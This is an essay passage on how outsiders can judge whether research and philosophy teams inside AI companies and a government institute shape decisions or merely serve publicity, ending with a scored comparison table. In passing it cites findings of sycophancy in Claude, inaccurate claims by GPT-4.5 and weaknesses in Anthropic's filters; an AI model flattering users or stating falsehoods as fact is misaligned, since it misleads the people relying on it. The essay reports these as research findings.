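Godfrey-Smith is judging the recruits and Pino is judging the employers, so both could be right. Pino's example, a model that admits ignorance, would also be a real contribution if it worked, because it would mislead fewer people. El Destape asks why company philosophers stayed out of public disputes such as Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon. Their silence is weak evidence, since employees may need permission to speak and may have argued their case internally.

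A philosopher's duties at an AI company are easier to check than the company's motive for the hire. Samuel Elgin described his consulting work in a comment on Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations*. He gives a model a moral dilemma, challenges the weak points in its reasoning and reports to the firm on how well the model argued. He is not involved in the programming, and the firm can do what it likes with his report.

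Sutherland told KALW that philosophers in fairly senior positions were writing the constitutions that set out the models' rules. Outsiders can compare a published constitution with the model's behaviour. Advisers usually leave no such record, so outsiders may be unable to tell an influential adviser from an ignored one.

Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind credits efforts to give models more humility with an industry-wide fall in hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. He may be right, but developers changed many other things over the same period. An outsider would need to know which philosophical idea developers used in training which model, and how the error rate changed afterwards, to check his claim.

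Writing the rules does not guarantee influence over larger decisions. H. Mustafa Akyol warns that institutions can turn philosophers into people who apply an established framework without questioning its legitimacy (essay introduced in *Your Sunday Read*, The Philosopher, 2026). A philosopher with a senior title would still be in a service role if they could decide how a model should explain its refusals but had no say in whether the company should build a more powerful one.

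Some philosophers want authors to disclose their ties to the AI industry. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* describes an open letter, with more than 150 signatories, that asks philosophy journals to require this. In 2021, Bietti had called for similar openness about funding. Disclosure takes little effort and would help readers judge a published paper, but they still wouldn't learn about work that a company keeps private.

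### When good research is also good publicity

Research can improve both a company's decisions and its image. Anthropic used Clio to find weaknesses in its filters. The research improved its monitoring, and publishing the weaknesses made the company look open. Customers have good reason to trust a company that reports its mistakes, so earning their trust this way is not deceptive.

A team's influence may even come from concern for reputation. Biddle and colleagues expect ethics offices to have power when customers, the public or governments demand better conduct, or when investors or staff who are hard to replace threaten to leave. A product manager may listen to a psychologist partly because a scandal would be expensive.

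This kind of influence is weakest when a harm is profitable and outsiders are unlikely to notice it. Suppose a team finds that a new voice feature increases both subscriptions and loneliness. Publishing the result might earn the company some trust, but removing the feature would reduce its revenue every month. An outsider learns more from what the company does about the feature than from any number of findings that cost it no money.

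### A procedure for outsiders

An outsider can assess a team with public documents and a few interviews. Writing down what would count as passing each test before starting makes it harder to lower the standard for an organisation you like.

An assessment can start with a dated list of the team's outputs over the past two or three years, including datasets and tests as well as papers. Archived web pages are useful because companies rearrange their sites. Wilfley and colleagues used an archive to discover that OpenAI had changed the label on a 2023 article from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety". A long list proves little, because a company can turn one study into five posts. The list also leaves out anything that managers stopped, so it helps to ask former staff what is missing.

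The next test is how many findings were unwelcome to the employer. Such findings might lead customers to buy less from a company or regulators to step in, or might undermine a minister's policy if the employer is a government institute. Two people should classify the findings separately and then compare their answers. A company can inflate its count by publishing problems it has already fixed, or dangers that make its product sound impressive, so the reviewers should also record whether each problem was still unresolved at publication and whether the finding appeared in the summary or only in an appendix. There is no correct share of unwelcome findings, but a team that has published 30 studies without any should have to explain why.

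One sign of real contribution is a decision that the company would have made differently without the research. Good evidence consists of a dated finding, a later change, and an explanation, from someone who did the research, of how the finding led to the change. Former employees are especially useful witnesses because they have less reason to flatter the company. A statement that research "informed" a product is weaker evidence, since a company can credit its researchers with a change it had already planned.

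The next step is to find out who controls the data and who can stop a publication. Useful evidence includes written policies, contract terms and the experience of named researchers. Reviewers can be slow even under a generous policy, so it helps to ask how long recent papers took to get from first draft to release. Organisations can also be selective about access to data, quickly approving studies of productivity but long delaying studies of dependence. Biddle and colleagues would also ask whether current and former staff can criticise the organisation freely.

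They argue that a company advertising its ethics work has a duty to answer such questions, and that a failure to answer is a reason to suspect ethics washing. But silence is only weak evidence, because press offices ignore many enquiries for ordinary reasons. A thoughtful reply doesn't prove much either if a skilled press officer wrote it. It is more useful to request the review policy itself, or an example of a project that the team stopped or changed.

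The most informative test is how an organisation treated a finding that threatened a launch, a source of income or a political promise. It matters whether the finding became public, and whether the researchers still had their jobs, budget and subject a year later. Court filings and named former staff are the best sources. An organisation can avoid this test by never studying anything contentious, or by waiting until journalists lose interest before it breaks up the team. If an evaluator finds no conflict, the result is unknown, because the team may never have faced one.

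### The procedure applied to three teams

The table applies these tests to three teams. Data and publication have separate rows because their results differ. A mark of "met" or "not met" requires a public document or a named witness. If the only evidence is anonymous accounts, the result is "unknown." "Met" means that at least one good example exists, not that the team always passes.

| Test | Anthropic, societal impacts | OpenAI, economic research | UK AI Security Institute, Human Influence |
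|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can list dated outputs | Met | Met | Met |
| Some findings were unwelcome to the employer | Met: failures of its filters, sycophancy in Claude | Met: jobs at risk from automation | Unknown: the findings mainly embarrass companies |
| A decision changed because of a finding | Met: training on relationship advice | Unknown | Unknown |
| The team can use the data it needs | Met: Claude conversations, through Clio | Met: ChatGPT usage data | Met: data from its own trials |
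| The employer can't block a paper to protect its image | Not met: Anthropic approves publications | Not met: Brundage described extensive review in 2024 | Unknown |
| The team and its findings survived a conflict | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

OpenAI's mark for conflict was the hardest to decide. The accounts of departures and sidelined projects come from anonymous sources, OpenAI denies suppressing research, and the team still publishes on job losses. The evidence favours "not met", and the mark could be settled if a former economist described a blocked paper on the record.

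Anthropic has the best evidence that research changed a decision, but neither of its clearest examples, removing spammers and training on relationship advice, involved a serious conflict with its commercial interests. Many customers would prefer a chatbot that gives franker advice.

The Human Influence team has four unknowns partly because it works for a government. Its report that GPT-4.5 made inaccurate claims was awkward for OpenAI but not obviously for ministers. A study showing that a government chatbot misled people about their benefits would be a better test of the institute's independence, especially if the team finished it shortly before an election.

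Each organisation could replace some of these unknowns with evidence. The British institute could publish its rules for clearing research, and OpenAI could name a product or policy decision that its economists changed. Anthropic could invite an outside observer to follow one contentious study from the first question to the final decision, as Meta did for its election research.
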